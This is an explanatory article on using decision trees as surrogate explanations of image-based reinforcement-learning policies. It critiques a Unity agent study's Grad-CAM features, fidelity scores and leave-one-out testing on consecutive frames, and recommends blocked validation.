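# Decision trees as global explanations of vision-based reinforcement-learning policies: how faithful they are and how to test them

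## What it means to explain a visual policy with a decision tree

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for the results. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. When it observes images, such as camera or game frames, the policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent stops in one scene and moves on in another. One way to explain the policy is to leave the network unchanged and fit a second, much simpler model to its behaviour. Researchers most often choose a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no tests. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works that fit a tree to a trained agent and nine that fit a graph, the next most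 common form.

The simple model is called a surrogate. A global surrogate is meant to explain the whole policy, while a local one covers only the neighbourhood of a single decision. Both are post-hoc explanations because they are built after the policy is trained. Saulières lists another ten works that train a tree as the policy from the start. In those works the tree is the agent, so there is no other model it has to match, as there is for a surrogate.

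### From image to action

An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which may be zero or negative. The return is the total reward over the episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Some policies are deterministic and choose exactly one action for each observation, while others give each action a probability. Anyone who compares a policy of the second kind with a tree has to say whether "the network's action" means the action sampled or the most probable one.

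A visual policy typically begins with convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter slides across the image, multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. This produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of colour. The next layer does the same to those maps and responds to combinations of patterns. After the last convolutional layer, the network puts the maps into a single list of numbers, and ordinary layers turn that list into a score for each action.

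Hachaj and Piekarczyk (2025), in *On Explainability of Reinforcement Learning-Based Machine Learning Agents*, describe a small network of this type for an agent in the Unity game engine. Its input is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. The network applies 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 32 filters of 4 by 4. This produces a list of 6,272 numbers, which layers of only 16 units each reduce to the action scores. Even in a network this small, one could not look up a rule such as "stop at the edge" in any single place.

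### Growing a tree from recorded frames

The surrogate procedure starts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. The experimenter runs the agent for some number of episodes and records each observation with the action the network chose. A tree-growing algorithm then fits a classifier to this record, with the observations (or features computed from them) as inputs and the actions as labels. Finally, a person reads the tree. Every path from the top to a leaf is a set of conditions joined by "and", so it can be read as a rule. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define an explanation of a tree's prediction as such a rule in *REASONX*, a tool for querying decision trees.

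The labels in this data set are the network's actions, whether or not they are good. If an agent walks off the same ledge in every episode, a surrogate is correct only if it predicts that step, even if stopping would have been better.

The usual algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) describes how it works on an agent's recorded states and actions. All the recorded frames start in one node. For every feature and every threshold, CART splits the frames into those below the threshold and those at or above it, and measures how well the split separates the actions. It keeps the best split, then repeats the search within each of the two groups until it meets a stopping condition. Each leaf predicts the most common action among its frames. The search is exhaustive but takes little compute when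 there are few features. A feature with m distinct values in the data offers m − 1 thresholds (Loh, 2011, *Classification and regression trees*).

To measure how well a division sorts the actions, CART uses Gini impurity. If p(a) is the share of a node's frames that carry action a, the impurity is

G = 1 − Σ p(a)², summed over the actions.

This is the probability that two frames drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different actions. It is zero when all the frames have the same action.

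In an invented set of ten frames, the network chose "forward" six times and "stop" four times, so the impurity before any split is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. One feature is the share of the central image region that a platform fills. Five frames fall below a threshold on this feature, four with "stop" and one with "forward", and the other five are all "forward". The mixed group has impurity 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, and the pure group has 0. Each group holds half the frames, so the weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.16, which is 0.32 lower than before the split. A threshold on an irrelevant feature, perhaps the brightness of the sky, might leave three "forward" and two "stop" frames on each side. Both groups would then have impurity 0.48 and the gain would be zero, so CART would split on the platform feature.

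If growth ends there, the tree's rule is to stop when there is little platform in the centre and go forward otherwise, which matches the network on nine of the ten frames. Matching the tenth is easy with enough features to choose from. One more threshold will separate the misclassified "forward" frame from the other four frames in its leaf on any feature where it has the highest or lowest value of the five, and a dozen unrelated features will almost always include one. But a rule based on one frame may reflect only an accident of the sample, and the next hundred frames may contradict it.

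One common way to limit a tree's size is to cap its depth, the number of tests on the longest path. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so depth 3 allows up to eight rules and depth 10 up to 1,024. Another is pruning, in which CART first grows a tree that is too large and then cuts branches back. Loh (2014) explains in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* that the algorithm chooses the size with the lowest cross-validated error. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, ten by default, and holds out each part in turn to test a tree fitted to the rest.

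Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the standard argument for growing branches and pruning them later. A test that achieves little by itself may make a very useful test possible one level down, and an algorithm that stops at the first small gain will never find the second test. For a surrogate, though, a depth limit can be justified independently of error, because a person has to read the tree.

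### Why the tree does not get the pixels

Hachaj and Piekarczyk give two reasons not to give the tree the same image as the network, though that would be simplest. First, even a 48-by-48-pixel image contains 2,304 values per colour channel, far too many to build an explanation from. Second, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and only the arrangement of pixels relative to one another can be interpreted.

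The first problem is serious even for one channel. If each of the 2,304 pixels can take 256 levels, CART may have to consider up to 255 thresholds per pixel, or 587,520 candidate tests at the top node. With only a few hundred recorded frames, some of those tests will sort the actions well by luck. The second problem would remain even with unlimited data. A convolutional filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs, whereas a tree of this kind tests one pixel at a time. If an object moves two pixels to the right, different pixels change, so the tree needs more branches to express what a human reader would see as the same situation. The tree would also have rules such as "if the red value at row 17, column 31 is at least 0.4", which are no easier to understand than the weights.

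Experimenters therefore first compute semantic features, which describe objects and places, such as the share of the lower image region that a platform fills. A person can read and understand a tree that uses a dozen such features. Bewley and Lawry assume that every feature has a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity, and acknowledge that this skips a difficult stage of the work. For a visual policy, someone has to do that stage, either by hand or with another learned model.

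A tree that splits on features does not have the same input as the network. If two frames have identical feature values, but the network goes forward in one and stops in the other because of a texture that the features omit, no tree over those features can match both decisions, whatever its depth. A poor match can therefore mean either that the tree is too small or that the features leave out something the network responds to. A larger tree helps only if the problem is size.

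### Fidelity, and the states it refers to

Fidelity, or agreement, is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the model it is meant to explain. Write π(s) for the network's action in state s, φ(s) for the features computed from the image of that state, and T for the tree. Then

F(T, π; D) = E( I{T(φ(s)) = π(s)} ), with s drawn from D,

where I is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over the distribution D. In practice one collects n states from D and reports the fraction on which tree and network agree.

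A fidelity figure is meaningless unless the D in that formula is specified. If an agent on a long straight track goes forward in 95 per cent of all frames, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "forward" has a fidelity of 0.95 on those frames. On frames from the corners, where the agent goes forward only half the time, the same tree has a fidelity of 0.5. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own distribution of frames. The distribution also depends on whether the network or the tree controls the agent, because the tree's mistakes lead to states the network would not have reached.

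The term "fidelity" is older than deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to imitate a trained classifier. The paper defined fidelity as the percentage of test-set examples on which the tree's classification agrees with the network's, and distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage on which the tree is correct. On four data sets, covering heart disease, congressional votes and two DNA problems, fidelity ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent. The distinction matters because a tree can be correct more often than it agrees with the network. On the task of recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, the extracted trees were correct on 87.6 per cent of test examples but agreed with their networks on only 85.7 per cent.

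Craven's thesis sets two conditions on the examples that measure fidelity. The algorithm must not have used them to build the tree, or the estimate will be biased; and they must come from the true distribution of the domain, so that each kind of case counts as often as it actually occurs. The thesis also contains some evidence on what happens when the distribution is wrong during fitting. TREPAN can make up additional inputs and query the network about them, and normally it imitates the training data when it does so. When Craven had it draw the inputs uniformly instead, fidelity on real test examples became considerably worse in three of six domains, because the algorithm was refining the tree in regions where data hardly ever occur. (Visual policies make this kind of querying awkward in any case. The network accepts images only, so somebody would first have to turn a made-up list of feature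 values into a picture.)

One of Craven's experiments is an early case of a surrogate tree for a reinforcement-learning agent. Crites and Barto had trained a network to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with downward traffic only, recorded 16,623 pairs of state and action, and extracted a tree with just four internal nodes. On fresh runs, the tree's fidelity was 89.4 per cent for downward traffic, 90.8 per cent with some upward traffic added, and 91.9 per cent with twice as much upward traffic. Its fidelity under traffic it was not fitted to is good evidence that it describes the network's policy, but the inputs were button presses, waiting times and car positions, which were already meaningful and did not have to be extracted from an image.

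When there are few recorded frames, experimenters may be reluctant to set many aside for testing. They can instead use leave-one-out testing, where a tree fitted to all the other frames predicts each frame in turn. Leave-one-out accuracy is the share of frames predicted correctly, and measuring it on 500 frames requires 500 trees. For a surrogate tree, a prediction is correct if it matches the network's.

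### Four demands on a surrogate tree

People who call a surrogate tree "faithful" may mean that it takes the same actions as the network, earns the same return, or acts for the same reasons. They usually also want it to be readable. A tree can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Fidelity measures how often the tree and the policy choose the same action. It counts every disagreement equally, although some affect return more than others. In the elevator experiment, Craven checked the network's estimated values for the states where the tree and the network disagreed. In most of them, "stop" and "continue" had almost the same expected value, so either choice would have been acceptable. He found a similar pattern with a network that Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The extracted tree agreed with the network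 on the direction of the next day's move only about 80 per cent of the time, yet trading on either one's predictions over the 216-day test period produced nearly the same profit curve. Craven attributes this to the many network predictions that were close to zero, where the sign flips easily and little money is at stake.

This was one tree over one stretch of time, and the simulated trades had no effect on later prices. An agent's actions do affect what comes next, and the opposite discrepancy is then possible. A tree that agrees with the network on 99 per cent of frames will still earn a poor return if the remaining one per cent are the frames at the edge of a cliff. Detecting this requires a closed-loop test, in which the tree chooses the actions. Whether agreement or return matters more depends on what the tree is for. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box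 Agent?* treats using a black box to build a readable replacement as a separate goal, for which the key metric is accuracy. For an agent, the natural counterpart of accuracy is return, and a replacement that outperforms the network is welcome. As an explanation of the network, however, the same tree would be misleading wherever it does better.

It is harder to establish that the tree and the network choose actions for the same reasons. Suppose that in some game every platform casts a shadow, and that the network responds to the platform's edge while CART puts its threshold on the shadow. If the tree and the network agree on every recorded frame, no score computed from those frames can reveal the difference. It would show only in a scene with a platform but no shadow, or a shadow but no platform. State and colleagues require high fidelity before treating statements about a surrogate tree as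 statements about the model it approximates. That seems right as a minimum, but the shadow example shows that high fidelity is not enough.

Craven and Shavlik concede that measuring readability is problematic, so they count a tree's internal nodes and the symbols in its tests instead. They also capped their trees at 15 internal nodes. How much fidelity the cap sacrifices depends on the problem. When Craven let trees grow to 31 nodes on a task that converts English text to pronunciation, agreement kept rising with size, so shorter trees were less faithful. Node counts are also a poor measure of readability if the tests themselves don't make sense. A tree with three tests on single pixels would count as very simple, although nobody could say what it means.

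## A Unity agent explained by three trees

Each test in Hachaj and Piekarczyk's trees checks how much of an image region one kind of object fills, so a person can at least say what the test is about. The agent that the trees explain moves over a green floor under a blue sky. It must find a blue box, the platform, on which a gold cylinder rotates, then jump onto the platform and collect the cylinder before time runs out. An episode also ends in failure if the agent strays too far from the cylinder.

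The agent sees the scene through a camera. Its network has three outputs, and each selects one action at every step: move forward, move backward or stop; turn left, turn right or don't turn; jump or stay on the ground. The agent can therefore run, turn and jump in the same step, with 18 possible combinations.

Hachaj and Piekarczyk trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly runs the current policy and makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. They trained 12 networks, one for each combination of six image sizes, from 48 by 48 to 192 by 192 pixels, and two convolutional encoders. The "Simple" encoder has two convolutional layers and belongs to the small network described earlier. The "Nature" encoder has three and is named after the journal in which Mnih and colleagues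 published it in 2015. All 12 networks reached a success rate of 100 per cent within 1.5 million training steps.

The 12 agents' visible behaviour was much the same. Each turned until the platform came into view, moved towards it and jumped at the right moment. Hachaj and Piekarczyk think each network still worked slightly differently, because the encoders and image sizes differ. A surrogate that captured only the visible behaviour would be much the same for all 12, so the question is whether the trees also capture anything specific to each network.

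### Naming objects and regions

Computing a feature requires knowing what each pixel shows and where it is in the image. Hachaj and Piekarczyk determine what each pixel shows from a semantic segmentation, a copy of the image in which each pixel has an object class instead of a colour. Their trees refer to four classes: Platform, Collectible (the cylinder), Ground and Sky. The simulator supplies the segmentation, because it tracks which object it draws at each pixel. With a real camera, a second learned model would have to produce the segmentation, and its mistakes would affect the features. All the scores reported below are for trees with perfect object labels.

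Each feature pairs a position in the image with a class, as in South_Platform. The positions are regions in a grid of at most three by three, named like compass points. The top row is NorthWest, North and NorthEast, the middle region is Center, and South is the part of the view just in front of the agent's feet. Nine regions and four classes give 36 features, compared with 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour image.

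The number of regions depends on the resolution of the network's last convolutional layer, which later supplies the weights. Borders go at one third and two thirds of the layer's width and height, rounded down, so a layer two cells wide gets two columns. Hachaj and Piekarczyk list layer sizes from 4 by 4 to 20 by 20 for their six image sizes, which would mean a full grid at every image size. But the list cannot be right for both encoders. For 128-pixel images it gives 12 by 12 cells, which matches the diagram of the Nature network (64 filters and 9,216 numbers), while the diagram of the Simple network implies 14 by 14 (32 filters and 6,272 numbers).

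Both totals come out correctly if the filters move four positions at a time in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third, as is usual for these encoders. On that assumption, the Nature encoder shrinks a 48-pixel image to 2 by 2 cells, and the trees for that network had only four regions and 16 features. These small counts are inferred from the published design, but they might explain why that network has the lowest best score of the 12.

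### Weighting the pixels with Grad-CAM

A plain pixel count treats all parts of the image alike, although the network may respond to only a few. Hachaj and Piekarczyk weight the pixels using *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method that marks the image regions that matter most to one chosen output of a convolutional network.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise between recognising objects and retaining where they are, since the fully connected layers after it lose the spatial information. Suppose the layer has K filters, that filter k produces a map Aᵏ of n by m cells, and that y(c) is the network's score for action c. The first step is to compute the gradient of y(c) with respect to every cell, which measures how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging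 over the cells gives each filter one weight:

w(k, c) = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y(c) / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second step adds up the filters' maps with these weights, replaces negative values with zero and stretches the result to the range from 0 to 1:

M(c) = Scale( max(0, Σₖ w(k, c) Aᵏ) )

This produces a coarse heat map with one value per cell. Hachaj and Piekarczyk enlarge it to the size of the segmentation by giving each pixel the value of the nearest cell. For the Simple network with 64-pixel images, the map has 6 by 6 cells, so each of the nine regions contains only four different weights.

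Both steps discard information that can matter for an agent. Replacing negative values with zero removes everything that lowers the score. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this for image classification, where such pixels probably belong to another category in the picture. But the reader of an agent's explanation may want to know why it did not jump.

Grad-CAM weights each filter by its average gradient over the image, so the weight doesn't reflect how a response's effect varies with its position. Suppose a filter responds to platform edges, and a response on the left of the image raises the score for "turn left" by as much as a response on the right lowers it. The average gradient is then zero, so Grad-CAM gives the filter no weight, even though the score depends on it.

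*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that a related method, HiResCAM, reflects the locations the network used whenever the network ends in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and on natural images it often highlighted bigger and rounder areas than HiResCAM did. Switching to HiResCAM would not guarantee faithful maps for the Unity agents, because their networks have several fully connected layers after the encoder. Selvaraju and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a possible use of Grad-CAM, but they applied it to image classification, captioning and answering questions about images. Hachaj and Piekarczyk's description of Grad-CAM as a "solid theoretical foundation" for their method seems too strong.

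The printed heat maps for the Simple networks are mixed. Sometimes the brightest area covers the whole platform or cylinder, sometimes only part of it, and sometimes the target together with some of its surroundings. In one example, from the network with 48-pixel images, the brightest area covers only the target's surroundings. That network solved the task every time. We can't tell from the picture alone whether the network relied on the surroundings in that frame or the heat map failed to show what it relied on.

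### Computing one feature

Before using the heat map, Hachaj and Piekarczyk adjust it with two parameters. They raise each pixel's value to a power α of at least 1, which shrinks small values more than large ones, and apply a threshold t between 0 and 1 to remove the smallest. If v(p) is the weight of pixel p after both adjustments, then for a region R and an object class s

F(R, s) = Σ v(p) over the pixels of class s in R, divided by Σ v(p) over all pixels in R.

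The features of one region therefore add up to 1, or are all 0 if no pixel in the region has any weight.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the South region has 16 pixels. Four show the platform and have weight 0.75, and 12 show the ground and have weight 1/12. With α = 1 and t = 0, the platform pixels add up to 3 and the ground pixels to 1, so South_Platform is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Hachaj and Piekarczyk also tested a "naive" variant without Grad-CAM, where every pixel has weight 1 and South_Platform would be 4/16 = 0.25. Raising α to 2 would raise the Grad-CAM value to about 0.96, and a threshold of 0.1 with α = 1 would remove the ground pixels and make it 1.

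A test such as "South_Platform is above 0.5" therefore means something different in each variant. In the naive tree, it means that the platform fills more than half of the region, which anyone can check by looking at the frame. In the Grad-CAM tree, it can be true when the platform fills only a quarter of the region, and a reader needs the heat map to check it. The division also removes information about how much the region mattered overall. If every weight in the South region were ten times smaller, South_Platform would still be 0.75.

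The published pseudocode contradicts the text about the threshold. In the text, α and t are meant to filter out small values, but the pseudocode keeps weights below t and sets all others to zero. In the example with t = 0.1, that rule would delete the platform and keep the ground, so South_Platform would be 0 instead of 1.

This is most likely a misprint, because the published scores do not fit the printed rule. No weight is below zero, so with t = 0 the rule would leave every feature empty and α would have no effect. But the scores at t = 0 change with α, ranging from 0.944 to 0.959 for the Simple network with 48-pixel images.

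A second ambiguity, harder to resolve, is which move each Grad-CAM map explains. Grad-CAM explains one score at a time, but each output has two or three scores, one per move. The pseudocode computes a map for each output without specifying the move. If the map is for the move the network chose, which seems the natural reading, the tree's inputs already depend on the move it has to predict.

### Reading the trees

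Because the network has three outputs, each setting of α and t produces three trees: one for moving forward or backward, one for turning and one for jumping. Hachaj and Piekarczyk grow them with CART and Gini impurity. They print the trees for the Simple network with 64-pixel images, α = 1 and t = 0.3, and trace the paths of two example frames through each tree.

In both frames the network chose "forward", and so did the tree. The path has four conditions:

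- Platform fills enough of the Center region.
- Ground fills enough of the South region.
- There is little Collectible in the Center region.
- There is some Ground in the SouthEast region.

Hachaj and Piekarczyk summarise this as moving forward when there is ground under the agent's "legs" and a platform and a collectible in front of it. The first half of the summary is fair, but the third condition sets an upper limit on the collectible's value, so the path doesn't support the idea that seeing the cylinder ahead makes the agent advance. The limit may be there because the cylinder looks small from a distance, so a low value picks out frames in which the agent still has some way to go. The fourth condition, which tests only the SouthEast corner, is also odd. Nothing in the task description favours the right side over the left, so this condition could easily be an accident of the recorded frames.

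The agent stayed on the ground in the first frame, where the South region had too little Platform and the SouthEast region had Ground but no Sky. It jumped in the second frame, where the South region contained Platform and relatively little Ground. Hachaj and Piekarczyk conclude that the agent jumps once it is close enough to the platform.

This is the most convincing of the published rules, because the platform reaches the bottom of the view only when it is near, which is when a jump is useful. But the cylinder also gets larger during the approach, and the ground takes up less of the picture. One would have to change the scene to find out which of these three changes the network responds to.

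The third path ends in "no turn" for both frames. According to the paper's summary, the agent does not turn if neither side of the image has enough Platform or Collectible pixels. This can't be the complete rule, because at the start of an episode the agent may see no platform on either side, and it then turns to search. Either the path has a further condition that the summary omits, or the tree is wrong about how the agent searches.

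Other studies could copy the histograms in the printed trees. Each test has one, showing the feature's values in the recorded frames, with the threshold marked and the actions in different colours. Readers can see whether a threshold separates hundreds of frames or only a handful, and so how much to trust the rule.

### What the trees scored

After training, Hachaj and Piekarczyk recorded 1,000 consecutive frames from each of the 12 agents, along with the segmentations. They then ran leave-one-out tests, with 1,000 rounds of 999 frames for fitting and one for testing. What they call accuracy is fidelity to the network. The score pools the three outputs:

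ACC = correct predictions for all three outputs / all predictions for all three outputs

Every score therefore summarises 3,000 predictions. The score was computed for the naive variant and for 24 Grad-CAM settings, with α at 1, 2, 3 or 5 and t from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Across 12 networks, this required 900,000 trees.

The pooled score is higher than the share of frames on which all three trees are right, unless their errors always fall on the same frames. The best score, 0.984, corresponds to about 48 errors in 3,000 predictions. If each error fell on a different frame, the trees would reproduce the agent's complete action on 95.2 per cent of frames. For the network whose best score is 0.922, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 76.6 per cent.

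The table shows scores for the naive variant, the unmodified Grad-CAM map (α = 1, t = 0) and whichever Grad-CAM setting scored best.

| Encoder | Image size | Naive | α = 1, t = 0 | Best of 24 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 48 × 48 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.959 | α = 1, t = 0 |
| Simple | 56 × 56 | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.984 | α = 1, t = 0.2 or α = 3, t = 0.1 |
| Simple | 64 × 64 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.982 | α = 1, t = 0.3 |
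| Simple | 96 × 96 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.973 | α = 3, t = 0 |
| Simple | 128 × 128 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 | α = 1, t = 0.2 |
| Simple | 192 × 192 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.945 | α = 2 or 3, t = 0 |
| Nature | 48 × 48 | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.922 | α = 1, t = 0.2 |
| Nature | 56 × 56 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.973 | α = 2, t = 0.1 |
| Nature | 64 × 64 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.961 | α = 1, t = 0.1 |
| Nature | 96 × 96 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.926 | α = 1, t = 0.1 |
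| Nature | 128 × 128 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.968 | α = 1 or 2, t = 0 |
| Nature | 192 × 192 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.967 | α = 1, t = 0 |

The naive trees already score between 0.911 and 0.967. All these figures may be inflated because they come from consecutive frames, which are often nearly identical. Comparing the variants is still informative because both are evaluated on the same frames.

The best Grad-CAM setting beats the naive variant on every network, by between 0.003 and 0.023, or roughly 9 to 69 predictions out of 3,000. But Hachaj and Piekarczyk try 24 Grad-CAM settings on each network and only one naive variant, and they pick the best setting by the same score that they report, so some of the gain may be luck. A fairer comparison would use one setting for all networks, and the obvious choice is the unmodified heat map. With that setting, the average gain falls from 0.013 to 0.008, and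 the Grad-CAM trees do worse than the naive ones on two networks (Simple at 128 pixels and Nature at 48).

Ten of the 12 networks still show an improvement, so the weighting probably helps a little. It may be more important that the areas of four kinds of object in a few image regions predict most of what these agents do on the recorded frames, without the weighting or any other information from inside the network. A reader can also check these naive features by eye, so for someone who wants an explanation, an additional percentage point of agreement hardly seems worth using features that need a heat map to interpret.

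Heavy filtering lowers the score. With α = 5 and t = 0.5, a pixel counts only if its heat-map value is at least 0.87, assuming that the threshold removes small weights. At 96 pixels, these settings reduce the score to 0.846 for the Simple network and 0.819 for the Nature network, well below the naive trees. Hachaj and Piekarczyk conclude that a good approximation needs no additional adjustment of the heat map. They also found no relationship between image size and accuracy. The table supports this, since both encoders do best at 56 pixels, but Simple does worst at 192 and Nature at 48.

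These results are best quoted from the article's tables, because the abstract and discussion disagree with them. The abstract gives an accuracy range of 0.945 to 0.968, but the best scores per network in the tables range from 0.922 to 0.984. The discussion gives the correct range for the Simple encoder but puts the top score for Nature at 0.968, although the table has 0.973 for 56-pixel images. The abstract's range seems to combine the bottom of the discussion's range for Simple with the top of its range for Nature.

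The discussion also states that t did not exceed 2 and α did not exceed 0.2. The symbols are evidently swapped, since α was never below 1. Even with the symbols corrected, the statement does not match the best settings in the table, which include α = 3 for one network and t = 0.3 for another. The trees shown in the article come from the second network.

The missing information about the trees' size matters more. The captions of the forward–backward tree and the turning tree give a maximum depth of 4, which allows up to 16 leaves. No limit is given in the caption of the jumping tree, the description of the leave-one-out test or the tables of scores, and scikit-learn, the library that Hachaj and Piekarczyk used, sets none by default. The trees that scored 0.982 for this network may therefore be considerably larger than the ones a reader can inspect. Hachaj and Piekarczyk acknowledge a trade-off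 between accuracy and depth but report no scores by depth, so the article doesn't show how faithful the readable trees are.

### How far the method reaches

Hachaj and Piekarczyk write that the method can be used to estimate the causes of specific decisions and to check whether the network decides as expected. They say it should also reveal seemingly chaotic behaviour caused by biased data, a badly designed reward or poor generalisation. Their experiment does not test this last claim, since all 12 agents solved the task every time and none had a known fault. A direct test would be to train an agent with a deliberate flaw and give its trees to people who don't know what the flaw is.

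They say the method suits scenes that divide cleanly into a few object classes and agents with a clear goal and few actions. The tree might become deeper and harder to read if the agent could choose among a dozen directions of rotation, or if there were more object classes. They tested the method in one simulated environment, with images no larger than 192 by 192 pixels. They leave open how well it would work in complex real environments, but expect increasingly realistic simulators to help.

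Hachaj and Piekarczyk also suggest that the tree could replace the network, which they think would require a fast, lightweight version of Grad-CAM. Even a fast version would need the network's activations and gradients for every frame, so a tree with Grad-CAM features could choose actions only while the network ran alongside it. The naive tree doesn't need the network and could in principle control the agent by itself, given a segmentation. They did not have either kind of tree control the agent.

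*Explainability of reinforcement learning agents within simulated environments* (Camilleri, 2025), a bachelor's dissertation at the University of Malta, gives some idea of how surrogate models perform in other environments that use the same Unity toolkit. Camilleri recorded observations and actions from agents in three environments and fitted surrogate models to them. The project also used saliency maps and SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from each input feature. The surrogates approximated the agents reliably when the agents chose among discrete actions, but did less well with continuous control, where the model has to predict a quantity such as a force. Camilleri attributes this to the complexity of the observations and noisier targets.

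The first result fits the Unity platform agent, whose three outputs are all discrete. The second suggests that the high scores might not carry over to an agent with continuous steering. Camilleri also found that decision trees gave readable rules but were constrained by the large number of values in the agents' observations. The region grid avoids that problem by reducing each image to at most 36 numbers.

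## What the leave-one-out score of the Unity trees shows

Hachaj and Piekarczyk had a good reason to choose leave-one-out testing, because they had only 1,000 frames per agent. Each tree learns from 999 frames, almost as many as a tree fitted to the whole recording. If they had used half the frames for fitting and half for testing, each tree would have learned from only 500 and would probably have matched the network less often. Leave-one-out also tests every frame exactly once, so the score doesn't depend on how the frames are randomly split.

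If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the score is also almost unbiased. Let A(m) be the accuracy on a new example that trees fitted to m examples achieve on average, taken over all samples of that size. In each round of a leave-one-out test with n examples, the held-out example is a fresh draw that has nothing to do with the other n − 1. The expected result of every round is therefore A(n − 1), and so is the expected average:

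E(leave-one-out accuracy) = A(n − 1)

For the Unity trees this would be A(999), which can hardly differ from A(1,000). But the argument holds only if the held-out example is independent of the training data. Frame 500 of a recording is not, because frames 499 and 501 stay in the training data when the test holds it out.

### Near-copies of the held-out frame

Hachaj and Piekarczyk don't say how many episodes their 1,000 consecutive frames cover, or how much time passes between frames. If an agent made ten decisions per second, its recording would last 100 seconds. The platform and the features would barely change from one frame to the next, and the network would usually repeat its action. The training data would then nearly always contain the frames just before and after the held-out one, which would show almost the same scene and most often have the same label.

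A very simple baseline shows how much this could be worth. It ignores the image and predicts that the network will do whatever it did one frame earlier, so it is wrong only when the action changes. With k changes in 1,000 frames, which form 999 pairs of neighbours, its accuracy is

1 − k/999

Thirty changes in one output give the baseline a score of 0.970. Its pooled score is 1 minus the total number of changes in all three outputs divided by 2,997. The baseline would therefore equal the best published score, 0.984, if the outputs changed 48 times in total. For the network whose best score is 0.922, it would equal that score at 234 changes. With fewer changes than these, the baseline would beat the trees.

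Hachaj and Piekarczyk report neither the baseline nor the number of changes, which is hard to guess. An agent that runs straight at the platform rarely changes its moves, but one that corrects its heading every few frames or samples its moves from the network's probabilities changes them often. The baseline makes two errors on a jump command that lasts a single frame, one when it starts and one when it ends. Anyone with the recordings could count the changes in a few minutes.

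The trees receive neither the frame number nor the previous action, so they can't apply the baseline's rule directly, but a deep tree can approximate it. Suppose the network turns left for 12 frames because of something the features omit. During those frames East_Sky drifts from 0.61 to 0.64, and no other frame in the recording has a value in that range. A tree without a depth limit can isolate the 12 frames with two thresholds and label the leaf "left". When the test holds out one of these frames, the other 11 still produce the leaf, and the held-out frame almost always falls into it. The test therefore counts nearly all 12 predictions as correct, although the leaf reflects only one occasion when the agent turned left while the sky filled about 62 per cent of that region.

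A tree of depth 4 can do this much less. It has at most 16 leaves for 1,000 frames, an average of more than 60 frames per leaf, so it will seldom use two of its tests on 12 frames. Most of its leaves must rely on conditions that recur. A deep tree's score can therefore be more inflated than a shallow tree's, and the trees behind the published scores may have had no depth limit.

The inflation can be large in principle. An agent might toss a coin every 20 frames to decide whether to turn left or right for the next 20. A recording of 1,000 frames would contain 50 stretches and about 25 changes of direction, so repeating the last action would score about 0.975. A deep tree could score nearly as high if each stretch had its own range of feature values. In a new episode, the same tree would match the agent's action half the time, because the coin toss can't be predicted from the picture.

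The Unity agents obviously don't act at random. The printed rule for jumping makes sense for any approach to the platform, which suggests that the trees also capture recurring patterns. We can't tell from the leave-one-out test how much of a score such as 0.97 comes from these patterns and how much comes from near-copies.

### Holding out whole episodes

Blocked validation removes the near-copies from the training data by holding out a whole stretch of time. If a recording contains several episodes, each episode is a natural block. Each round fits the tree to all but one episode and tests it on every frame of the episode left out, until every episode has been tested. Frames from other episodes may still resemble the test frames because the agent repeatedly approaches the same kind of platform, but that resemblance is legitimate, since future episodes will have it too.

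A single long recording also needs a gap between the test block and the frames used for fitting. For example, one could cut 1,000 frames into ten blocks of 100 and discard 20 frames on each side of the test block, which leaves 860 frames for fitting, or 880 if the test block is at either end. The gap should be long enough that frames on its two sides are no more alike than two frames picked at random from the recording. One can check this by comparing feature values at increasing distances in time.

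Ecologists face the same problem when they track an animal with a transmitter, because successive positions are close together. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) discuss such sequences, along with other kinds of dependent data, in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. They compared blocked with random validation in simulations and case studies, and found blocking almost always more appropriate for predicting new data or selecting causal predictors. They recommend blocking wherever the data have a dependence structure, even if the fitted model's errors show no visible correlation.

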